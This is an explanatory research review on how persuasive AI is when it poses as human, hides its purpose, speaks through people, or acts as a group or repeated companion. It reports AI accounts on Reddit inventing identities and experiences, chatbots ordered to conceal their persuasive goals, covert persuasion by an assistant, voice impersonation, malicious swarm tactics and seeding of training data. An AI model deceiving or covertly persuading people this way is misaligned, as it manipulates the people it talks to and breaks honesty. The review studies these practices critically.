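In Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and GPT-4o argued against it. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference.

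However, people who were told they were talking to an "expert" had to infer that the expert was human. In comments afterwards, 45 percent of that group clearly referred to a human and 21 percent suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. If only about half of the group believed they were talking to a human, the experiment would show only about half of any advantage that comes from seeming human.

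*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a much more elaborate deception. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with participants about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Some participants knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers wrote backstories, added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

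Participants who knew they were talking to an AI became about 7 points less confident in the theory, compared with about 13 points for those who thought they were talking to a person. The difference was 5.88 points, with a confidence interval from 2.58 to 9.17. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the reverse because they thought people would feel less judged by a machine. Instead, participants saw the AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds.

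The true difference may be smaller. The researchers removed 87 people from the human group because they doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 182. They had no equivalent reason to remove anyone from the AI group, so the people left in the human group may have been more trusting. The removed participants were similar in age, education and initial belief, but those comparisons don't measure trust.

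A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the 87 doubters had not changed their minds at all. The average fall for everyone assigned to a human partner would then be

(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 0) / 269 ≈ 8.7 points

and the human label's advantage would shrink from 5.9 points to 1.7. If the doubters instead moved by 7 points, like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the advantage would be about 4 points.

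Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues because health is a more personal subject than most conspiracy theories, and because people may have become more wary of AI between the two studies. The more thorough deception explains the difference at least as well. Together, the results suggest that posing as a human could help an AI persuade people when they really believe it and the subject is sensitive, but one experiment with this much selective removal isn't enough to establish that.

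### Disclosing the AI's purpose

A label can also fail to change anything because people already know what it tells them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in the week before the European Union began requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI. They had 1,500 UK adults each chat with a recent OpenAI model about one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had persuaded people on them before. Everyone learned that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy.

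One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuading with facts and its orders to hide that goal.

| Disclosure | Average change in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

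The AI label had practically no effect. After adjustment for the policies discussed, the difference between people who saw the label and people who saw none was 0.06 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of about 2 points either way. But 98 to 99 percent of people in every group, including those who saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The experiment shows that reminding people they are talking to an AI doesn't protect them from persuasion, but it didn't test what happens when they think the speaker is human.

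Revealing the instructions cut the shift roughly in half. People who saw them didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no disclosure. They also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. It is unclear which part of the disclosure made the difference. Everyone knew a campaign was behind the chat, so the most important revelation may have been that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal. Such orders would make almost any speaker seem dishonest.

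This result suggests that the experiments on presidential candidates by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues may understate how persuasive an AI with a hidden purpose could be, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. However, a simple notice of persuasive intent might reduce persuasion less than a card that also reveals an order to hide that intent.

Less specific warnings may not reduce a chatbot's influence. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human had no detectable effect on how right people felt they had been or on their willingness to repair the relationship. A stronger banner, which warned that the chatbot might validate them even when they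 were wrong, lowered their trust in the chatbot but had no detectable effect on either outcome.

Everyone in that experiment talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment could not test whether the flattery influenced people. It relies on earlier studies to show that there was an influence for the banners to reduce. People may also find flattery harder to discount than an argument, because they want to believe it.

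People sometimes trust an AI more than a person because they assume it has no agenda. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read an argument against their own position on a policy. They were more open to it when the researchers attributed it to AI. In the later experiments, they were also more willing to share such arguments and look for more information, and felt less animosity towards the other side. According to Tormala, people see AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

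People can be open to an argument without accepting it, so these results don't conflict with the finding that labels barely change opinions. The results suggest that an AI could make people less open to its arguments by posing as human, particularly if it would seem to be a political opponent. But an AI can easily lose the advantage of seeming neutral. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received the stronger of two warnings about a chatbot's political bias rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

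### What people guess about their opponent

Some researchers don't tell participants whether they are talking to a person or an AI, and ask them to guess afterwards. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short, structured debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, gender and politics. With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in 64.4 percent of the comparisons in which the two were not equally persuasive.

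*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, reports how often people correctly guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI. Those who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about three times in four. Those who debated another person did no better than chance, often mistaking their opponent for an AI.

A difference in persuasion between people who thought their opponent was human and people who thought it was an AI may not be an effect of that belief. The researchers randomly assigned the opponents but not the guesses, so something in the debate could have influenced both the guess and the change in opinion. Salvi and colleagues found borderline evidence that text seemed more human when it was easier to read or used "I" and "me" more.

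As an invented example, suppose GPT-4 argues well in 100 debates and poorly in another 100. The good arguments move people by 8 points and sound so polished that 90 percent of people guess that their opponent is an AI. The poor arguments move people by 2 points, and half of people guess this.

| Guess | Debates with good arguments | Debates with poor arguments | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90 | 50 | 5.9 points |
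| Human | 10 | 50 | 3.0 points |

People who guess that their opponent is an AI change their views almost twice as much, even though their beliefs about the opponent have no effect. Losing a debate could also affect the guess, if people who are losing decide that they must be up against a machine. An experiment avoids both problems by randomly choosing what to tell people about their opponent before the debate starts.

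### The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

The best-known test of AI posing as people took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to comment there without telling users about the experiment. They summarised their results in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous extended abstract.

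The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In all three, AI models wrote 16 replies, another model picked the best, and the account posted it after a delay of ten minutes to three hours.

| Condition | What the AI had to work with | Comments that earned a delta (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% (12 to 23) |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses about its author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% (13 to 25) |
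| Community aligned | The post, plus extra training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5 to 14) |
| Ordinary human comments | Not applicable | 3% (2 to 3) |

According to the researchers, forum users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Personalisation again added little. The model trained to write like successful members of the forum did worst of the three, so imitating the forum's style didn't help.

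The accounts' comments also included invented identities and experiences. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators had released. About 43 percent included a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience of trauma. About 65 percent appealed to personal experience, and 75 percent cited outside sources such as laws or research. Earlier studies of the forum had found that most human comments claimed no authority. The released comments aren't labeled by experimental condition, so they can't show whether the invented identities earned more deltas.

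The commenting had already finished when the researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, though people often describe the experiment as halted. The moderators told users in April. Many objected that they had never consented to take part, that the accounts had profiled them, and that the forum bans undisclosed AI. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers' draft was taken down, and the study's leader received a formal warning.

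Nobody paid the forum's users to read the comments, which is an important strength of the experiment. But it provides very little evidence on whether hiding the AI made it more persuasive, because all three conditions hid it. To measure the difference, the researchers would have needed a fourth group of comments openly labelled as AI.

The comparison with humans is also weak. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human commenters, and the human baseline includes hurried and careless comments, whereas each AI comment was selected from 16 drafts. In a fairer comparison, with individual users, the personalised AI did better than 98 percent of those who already had a strong record of earning deltas. This makes it hard to attribute the AI's whole advantage to careless human comments.

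Deleted posts could also have exaggerated the AI's advantage, but they probably didn't create it. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because users or moderators had since deleted the others. If the three conditions were about the same size, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas on the remaining posts. Even if it had earned none on the deleted ones, its rate would be about 70 / 1,061, or 6.6 percent, still more than twice the human baseline.

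A delta is also an imprecise measure of persuasion. Users can award one for a small change of view, and they do so publicly, in a forum that encourages open-mindedness. Unlike most people who come across a political message, they have asked strangers to argue with them.

### Posing as human changes what an AI can say

Experiments that vary only the label keep the message the same to isolate the effect of its apparent author. They therefore don't test the different messages an AI can use when it passes as human, as the Reddit accounts did. Such an AI can describe a childhood in poverty or twenty years as a nurse, which would sound absurd from a speaker known to be an AI. In the field experiments on canvassing, exchanging personal stories was what made the conversations persuasive. An AI that invents such stories might be more persuasive as a result, even if the label alone has no effect.

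Testing whether a human label matters more for personal stories than for factual arguments would require four groups. Two would read a message with a personal story, one told that a human wrote it and the other that an AI did. The other two would read a factual message of similar length, with the same two labels. If the human label mattered only for the personal story, the existing experiments would understate the advantage of posing as a person, because most of them use factual arguments. The researchers could use true stories from real people and tell participants about the deception afterwards.

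### Passing as human by voice

Voice might make the deception easier. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (De Wynter and Yuan, 2025) turned typed debates involving AI into audio, using two similar male voices. Listeners who didn't know AI was involved said they had changed their position 62 percent of the time, compared with about 34 percent for listeners who knew at least one debater was an AI and 35 percent for those who knew exactly which.

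That would be a much larger effect than any in the text experiments, but each group had only five listeners, so one or two unusually persuadable people could have produced it. Listeners could also count as having changed position if they moved towards a human debater. Their ratings before and after the debates show a smaller effect. The unaware group usually moved only slightly, and the other two groups didn't move at all.

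Current voice technology can fool people. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played listeners recordings of real voices and of AI copies. Listeners thought that a copy and the original belonged to the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. These listeners knew that some voices might be fake, whereas someone answering the phone usually has no reason to suspect it. But the recordings were short, so listeners couldn't hear the odd pauses or strange answers that might expose an AI in a long conversation.

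### Borrowing a trusted identity

An AI voice can imitate a particular person as well as sound human. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to stay home and save their votes for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the call and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

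Nobody knows whether the call kept anyone from voting. Kramer presumably used Biden's voice because it gave Democrats a reason to comply that the words alone did not. They might ignore a stranger who told them not to vote, but the same request from Biden would seem to show what their own side wanted.

The label experiments don't test this kind of influence, because the supposed human sources were policy experts, journalists and students whom participants had never met. We can infer little about a party leader, a family doctor or a sister from the finding that an unknown human persuades no better than an AI. Trust in a familiar person isn't always enough, however. Governor Rick Perry's recorded calls in Texas had no significant effect.

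Researchers could study borrowed identities without impersonating a politician. They could recruit pairs of friends, clone one friend's voice with permission, and play the other a message the first had approved. Some participants would hear it in their friend's voice and others in a stranger's, with the same words and sound quality. The difference between the two groups would measure the effect of the familiar voice.

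## What happens when a person delivers the AI's arguments?

An AI wouldn't need to fake a trusted identity if a trusted person delivered its arguments. A mouthpiece is a person who delivers arguments an AI composed, whether or not they know the source. Some speak the AI's words aloud, as a canvasser with an earpiece might, so listeners see a human face and body. Others write with an AI's help and put their own name and reputation behind the result. An AI might also convince someone who then sincerely argues the case to friends and relatives.

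No published experiment appears to have tested whether listeners change their minds when a person delivers a modern AI's arguments face to face. The closest evidence comes from older research on a different question.

### Speaking an AI's words

In the late 1970s the psychologist Stanley Milgram, known for his obedience experiments, began studying people who spoke someone else's words. The speaker heard the words through an earpiece and repeated them almost immediately, a technique called speech shadowing. Milgram named these pairs "cyranoids" after *Cyrano de Bergerac*, a play in which a poet tells an inarticulate nobleman what to say to a woman. In one pilot study, Milgram supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed. In a more systematic replication, *Revisiting Milgram's cyranoid method*, people again took a cyranoid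 for one person speaking independently.

In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) replaced the hidden human with a chatbot and called the combination an "echoborg". They ran three experiments with ten-minute conversations. In each, some participants read the chatbot's replies on a screen and others heard a person speak them.

| Instructions to participants | Replies on a screen | Replies from a person |
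|---|---|---|
| Work out which of two partners is human and which is a chatbot | 21 of 21 were right | 18 of 20 were right |
| Decide whether the partner is relaying a chatbot's words or only imitating a chatbot | 11 of 30 said imitating | 22 of 28 said imitating |
| Have a conversation with another participant | 14 of 21 sensed a computer | 3 of 20 sensed a computer |

Having a person speak a chatbot's replies didn't detectably help it pass as human when participants knew that one partner was a chatbot. When participants had no reason to expect a chatbot, the speaker hid it from most of them, but 15 of the 20 people who met the speaker still suspected acting or a script. They also felt less comfortable than people who read the replies (3.4 out of 10, compared with 5.5).

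Corti and Gillespie attribute the discomfort to the chatbots' odd replies, which seemed more awkward coming from a person. The delays probably made it worse, since replies took about four to six seconds on average. The chatbots, Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose, often failed to follow the conversation. A modern AI would have this problem much less often, so a person could probably voice its replies more convincingly.

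The experiments tested how people perceived the speaker, and nobody was trying to persuade them. In a later study, Corti and Gillespie (2016) found that people worked hardest to clear up misunderstandings when a chatbot's words came from a person they thought was speaking independently. That effort to understand might help a persuader, but it could also lead listeners to notice weak arguments.

A direct test of persuasion would compare a canvasser's own arguments with an AI's arguments delivered by the same canvasser, to show what the AI's content adds. It would also compare the canvasser delivering the AI's arguments with the AI delivering them itself, to show what the canvasser adds.

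### The limit of human speed

Much of AI's lead in typed chats came from how much it wrote. A person who reads its arguments aloud would lose most of that advantage, because they can't talk faster than anyone else. If they persuade people better than they would unaided, it must therefore be because the content is better, and if they do better than the AI itself, it must be because people trust them more.

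Using an AI's arguments would probably help ordinary people more than coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that ordinary survey participants moved opinion by 4.7 points in typed chats, while the debaters moved it by 9.7, about as much as an AI limited to human message length and speed. If that AI's messages were equally persuasive when a person sent them, an ordinary person's effect would roughly double, while a debater's would stay about the same on average.

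In a messaging app, a person delivering the AI's arguments could paste its replies, so their own speed would not limit how much information they convey. A doctor who did this with a patient would combine the AI's volume of information with an existing relationship. That might be more persuasive than either the doctor or the AI alone, but it is untested.

### Writing with an AI's help

Single written messages provide better evidence. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote a paragraph for each proposal, based on the writer's rating, notes or full text, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23 percent of the time and preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases.

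In a follow-up experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political statements before and after reading paragraphs that people had written with AI help or alone. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on a 0 to 100 scale than paragraphs the same people had written alone. Another 802 readers played a game in which they could keep 20 pence or entrust some of it to the writer, who might return more. They entrusted 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI.

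The persuasive advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writer, such as how confident or knowledgeable the writer seemed, and undetectable where it had changed them least. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the changed impressions matter. But the AI tended to change impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the explanation may simply be that weaker writers gain more from help.

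AI assistance can also improve results outside a survey. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints about financial companies that Americans submitted to a federal consumer agency. After ChatGPT's release, consumers won some form of relief in 49.3 percent of the complaints that detection software classed as probably AI-written, compared with 39.9 percent of those it classed as probably human-written.

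People who use AI may differ from other people in ways that affect their chances of getting relief. To account for this, Shin and colleagues used local differences in internet access and in how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predict AI use, and neither should otherwise affect a company's decision. On that assumption, AI assistance raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). Companies might still treat customers from some areas differently for reasons unrelated to AI use, but neither measure significantly predicted relief before ChatGPT existed.

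Shin and colleagues also ran three online experiments with 1,010 people acting as complaint handlers. Clearer, more professional versions of a complaint did better even though the facts were the same. A person who can't deliver information as fast as an AI could therefore still benefit from its wording. However, a complaint handler deciding on a refund has less reason to resist persuasion than someone defending a political belief.

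People may add little to an AI's text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which participants picked the most persuasive of several AI drafts, but their picks were not significantly more persuasive than drafts nobody had selected. If human editing adds so little, the person delivering the AI's arguments would matter mainly because of who they are. But the readers in Röttger's experiment were judging strangers, so it couldn't measure the effect of an established reputation.

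### When the assistant persuades the writer

A writing assistant can also change the opinion of the person using it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post for a simulated online discussion about social media. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and a control group wrote without one. Both the posts and the writers' answers to a later survey shifted towards the assistant's side.

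*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people, on topics such as the death penalty. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in attitudes.

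Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people partly persuading themselves when they write a view in their own name. Writing also takes more time and attention than reading, which could account for some of the difference.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) examines how people write with AI suggestions, using interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging the suggestions became a central activity and displaced some of the work of coming up with ideas. Writers still felt fully in control because they could always change the text.

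Someone who controlled a popular writing assistant could therefore influence both what people publish and what they believe. The writers would sincerely hold their new opinions and could defend them in later conversations without any help. But the experiments measured the writers' attitudes shortly after the task, so they don't show whether the writers went on to argue for those views or persuaded anyone.

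### Do persuaded people pass the argument on?

No experiment seems to have tested whether people persuaded by an AI go on to persuade others. The nearest evidence is a finding by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, reported by Stanford University (2025), that people were more willing to share opposing arguments attributed to AI. But people can share an argument without believing it or persuading anyone with it.

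*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) shows that conversations with AI can change political behaviour as well as stated attitudes. That makes it more plausible that some people would campaign for a view an AI gave them. But many people act on a political opinion without trying to persuade their friends.

Some people have published on a chatbot's behalf. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay by Lopez, describes a search through hundreds or more Reddit accounts. Typically, a user announced in spring 2025 that their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had "awakened". The user then posted long manifestos the chatbot had written about consciousness or AI rights, and later let it write almost all their comments. Some also shared prompts designed to produce similar characters in other people's chatbots. When ordinary forums removed the posts, users often created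 their own forums.

These cases show that some people will let a chatbot speak for them in public for weeks or months. They don't show how common this is, because Lopez went looking for such accounts. Many of the users were already interested in mysticism, used drugs heavily or had a mental illness, so their behavior is a poor guide to how most people would pass on an argument about tax policy. Users also copied prompts from one another, so human influence may explain some of the spread.

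How much onward persuasion would add depends on how many people each convert convinces. Call that number r:

r = share of converts who argue the case × people each one argues with × share of those people convinced

As an invented example, suppose that one convert in five argues with three people and convinces one in ten of them. Then r = 0.2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.06. If every later round went equally well, the total number of converts would be

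total = direct converts / (1 − r)

so an AI that convinced 1,000 people directly would end up with about 1,064. With r at 0.5 the total would be 2,000, and at 1 or above the spread would continue until it ran out of people to convince.

Nobody knows the value of r for AI persuasion. It could be low if AI persuades mainly by supplying dozens of facts, because a convert will probably remember only a few. But converts often talk to people who know and trust them, which could make each fact more persuasive.

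### What a friend adds

An experiment without AI gives some idea of how much a personal relationship matters. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, an app called Outvote let people choose friends from their phone contacts and text them encouragement to vote. In a study published in 2021, Aaron Schein, Donald Green and colleagues used the app to estimate the effect of these messages. According to Columbia Data Science Institute's *Friend to friend texting may be the most effective voter mobilization tactic*, a text from a friend increased turnout about as much as door-to-door canvassing. Impactive, the company behind the app, puts the increase at 8.3 percentage points in *Largest ever study on relational organizing shows 8.3 percent increase in turnout* (2020).

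Texts from an organisation had a much smaller effect in the same election. VoteAmerica's *2018 November election warm SMS program evaluation* found that messages to subscribers of Vote.org, a voting website, raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points. The two programmes texted different people and the researchers analysed the results differently, so friendship may explain only part of the gap. Getting a friend to vote is also easier than changing the friend's mind, because many people already intend to vote and only need prompting.

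An AI could write such a message for a friend to send, but the recipient knows how that friend talks, and might suspect a script and treat the message as spam. Cyranoids went unnoticed, but Discover's *Cyranoids* points out that the volunteers in the replication had never met the speaker or the hidden source. Campaign volunteers also have a limited number of friends, so a campaign that relied on them would lose much of the scale that makes AI persuasion cheap.

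## Do groups and repeated contact make AI more persuasive?

Critics object that a single private chat leaves out two ways people form opinions: noticing what those around them think, and talking many times with someone they have come to trust. An AI could imitate the first by playing several characters at once and the second by becoming a daily companion. The experiments with several AI agents are small, and their results are mixed. The largest experiment on repeated contact found very little effect, but its participants encountered few arguments.

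Conformity is the tendency to match one's opinions or behaviour to a group's. Song, Tan and colleagues describe two reasons for it in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024): people want to fit in (normative influence), or they treat the group's agreement as evidence that it is right (informational influence). People can also agree with a group publicly without changing their minds. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) cites classic research in which majorities mostly produced this kind of public agreement, while dissenting minorities did more to change private judgement.

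### A second AI that gives in

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Rikuo Sasaki and Michimasa Inaba tested whether people conform to an AI. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and had an AI encourage them in a typed chat to improve their eating habits. In three of the four groups, a second AI joined the chat as another target of persuasion. It began sceptical, then either gave in on the third of five turns or held out to the end. In two of these groups, it first had a friendly five-turn chat with the participant about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

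The table compares attitude change in each group with attitude change in the group that had no second AI. The differences are in points on a five-point scale and are calculated from those Sasaki and Inaba report.

| Second AI | Friendly chat first | Difference from persuader alone | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in | Yes | +0.27 | No |
| Gave in | No | −0.16 | No |
| Held out | Yes | −0.36 | Yes |

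After a friendly chat, a second AI that gave in to the persuader produced 0.63 points more attitude change than one that held out, so the second AI's behaviour clearly mattered. But neither version that gave in produced detectably more attitude change than the persuader alone. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that persuasion weakens when a second AI holds out than that it improves when the second AI gives in.

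The friendly chat added 0.43 points when the second AI gave in. People may have been more willing to follow an AI they had got to know, or the five extra turns about healthy habits may have motivated them to improve. The extra turns can't have been enough on their own, because people who had the same chat with the AI that didn't give in changed least.

Participants' acceptance of the argument jumped on the turn when the second AI gave in. But they gave these ratings afterwards, while rereading the conversation. They had also practised judging whether an AI had been persuaded, which may have drawn their attention to that moment. The main outcome was how people said they would like to eat, and most people already think they should eat well. A political opinion might be harder to change this way.

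### Does the number of agents matter?

Song and colleagues had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Everyone saw the same arguments, so only the number of agents differed. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points on a six-point scale towards the agents' view, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away. People who faced five agents didn't differ significantly from those who faced one.

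Song and colleagues suggest that five agents pushed so hard that some people resisted to protect their independence, which psychologists call reactance. One participant compared the five agents to a "high school clique". But when the agents disagreed with them, people reported about as much pressure to agree from three agents as from five (3.8 out of 7 in both groups). With only about 30 people in each group, chance could easily explain why three agents seemed to work better than five. The lone agent moved people slightly away from its position.

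Larger groups of agents made people feel more pressure to agree but did not make the agents seem better informed. This makes sense if people assume the agents all run on the same software, so their agreement is only repetition.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people in group chats with GPT-4o agents. They kept the number of agents at three and varied whether the agents agreed with each other. In one condition, all three opposed the participant. In another, one opposed and two supported. The third began the same way, but the two supporters switched sides partway through. On factual statements, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents opposed the participant throughout. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

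This result is hard to attribute to agreement alone, because three opponents probably also present more opposing argument than one, and no participant faced just one AI. The clearest differences were in how much opinions changed, which includes movement away from the agents. Some participants found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected them of coordinating, and held their original view more firmly. Others dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men".

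Earlier findings were also mixed. According to Sasaki and Inaba's review, one study found that adding persuaders made people feel alienated and reduced persuasion, and another found that children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist.

### AI agents in human groups

An AI could also join a group made up mostly of people. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), group members spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape to randomly chosen partners. AI agents made up between none and three quarters of each group. When they were one eighth of the group, members' descriptions became more alike than in the all-human group, and the people's way of describing the shape prevailed. Agreement was 23 percent weaker than in the all-human group when AI agents were a third of the group, and 15 percent weaker when they were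 half. At three quarters, agreement recovered, but the group settled on the AI's way of describing the shape.

People at first resisted wording for shapes from partners they thought were AI, then adopted it as it spread through the group. But few people care how they describe a shape, so they had much less reason to resist than they would over a political belief.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) tested a single AI account that promoted accurate beliefs in a network of people. Participants followed the account and also sought out people whose views were close to the account's. The account had influence even though many participants suspected it was a bot. About 51 percent said afterwards that they had interacted with a bot, compared with 22 percent in a control group. An account promoting falsehoods might have less influence under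 the same suspicion.

### AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), a group of 22 researchers, warn that AI could create a false appearance of public agreement. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's reactions, and work across platforms with little human oversight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from simpler botnets and from sets of fake personas that people still direct.

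The concern depends on a chain of steps, some better supported than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An operator creates many accounts with different, lasting identities | People have run large networks of fake accounts, and the AI accounts in the Reddit experiment invented identities |
| The accounts join communities and copy their language and concerns | The Reddit accounts passed in one forum; doing this across many communities is a projection |
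| They support the same view in different words and like one another's posts | Older botnets did this crudely; convincing variety at scale is a projection |
| They test messages and spread the ones that work | Projection |
| Readers mistake them for independent people and move towards the apparent majority | Small experiments with mixed results, some of which told people that the agents were AI |
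| Readers repeat the view to others | Projection |

Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. They acknowledge that Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content. They argue that AI would remove the limits of cost and speed that held back such human-run campaigns. But making content cheaper wouldn't by itself get more of it to the other 99 percent of users.

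A swarm of AI accounts could mislead even a careful reader by making one source look like many. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that people who judge it independently are each right 60 percent of the time. If five such people endorse the claim, the odds that it is true are (0.6 / 0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. If one operator with the same accuracy controls all five accounts, the probability is only 60 percent. If the operator would have made the claim whether or not it was true, the accounts provide no evidence.

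The participants in Song's experiment knew that the agents were AI and didn't treat the agents' agreement as informative. A swarm of AI agents that passed as people might therefore be more persuasive. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same five comments and telling each participant, at random, that they came from five unrelated people, five AI agents or one AI.

A swarm might also influence people indirectly, by changing the answers they later get from chatbots. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are mainly meant to be collected by the software that gathers text for training language models.

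### How repetition could work

Repeated conversations could make an AI more persuasive by letting it remember a person's objections, return with new evidence and gradually earn trust. But later conversations could have less effect if the AI runs out of good arguments or has already persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. People might also start to resist if they notice that it keeps returning to the same subject.

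The effect can level off even if no conversation is less persuasive than the last, because opinions drift back in between. If each conversation moves opinion by g points, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next one, the shift after n conversations is

g × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Suppose g is 10 points, the conversations are a month apart, and r is 0.4, which is about what Hackenburg and colleagues found in their first study. The shift would be 10 points after one conversation, 14 after two and 15.6 after three, and would never exceed 16.7. More frequent conversations would leave less time for drift, so the limit would be higher, provided each conversation was still as persuasive.

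The invented numbers below show how the three possibilities would look in an experiment.

| Pattern | Shift after 1 conversation | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 5 | 10 | 18 | 30 |
| Levelling off | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Resistance | 5 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

To test whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate or people become resistant, researchers could give everyone eight conversations with the same AI and randomly choose how many of them were persuasive. They would need to measure opinions again weeks later, including those of people who quit. If the most irritated participants quit and were left out of the analysis, the effects could appear to accumulate even if many people had become resistant.

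### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The largest experiment on repeated contact is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built an AI assistant, and registered voters from three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive chat at the end.

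Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), roughly a tenth of the 0.36 standard deviations from the single open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing.

This is strong evidence that a chatbot achieves little by slipping arguments into everyday conversations, but a weak test of repetition. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, basic income never came up for 40 percent of the covert group. People averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income if the assistant argued for the policy and 1.8 if it argued against. The sentences that mentioned it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Eight open conversations might have had a very different effect.

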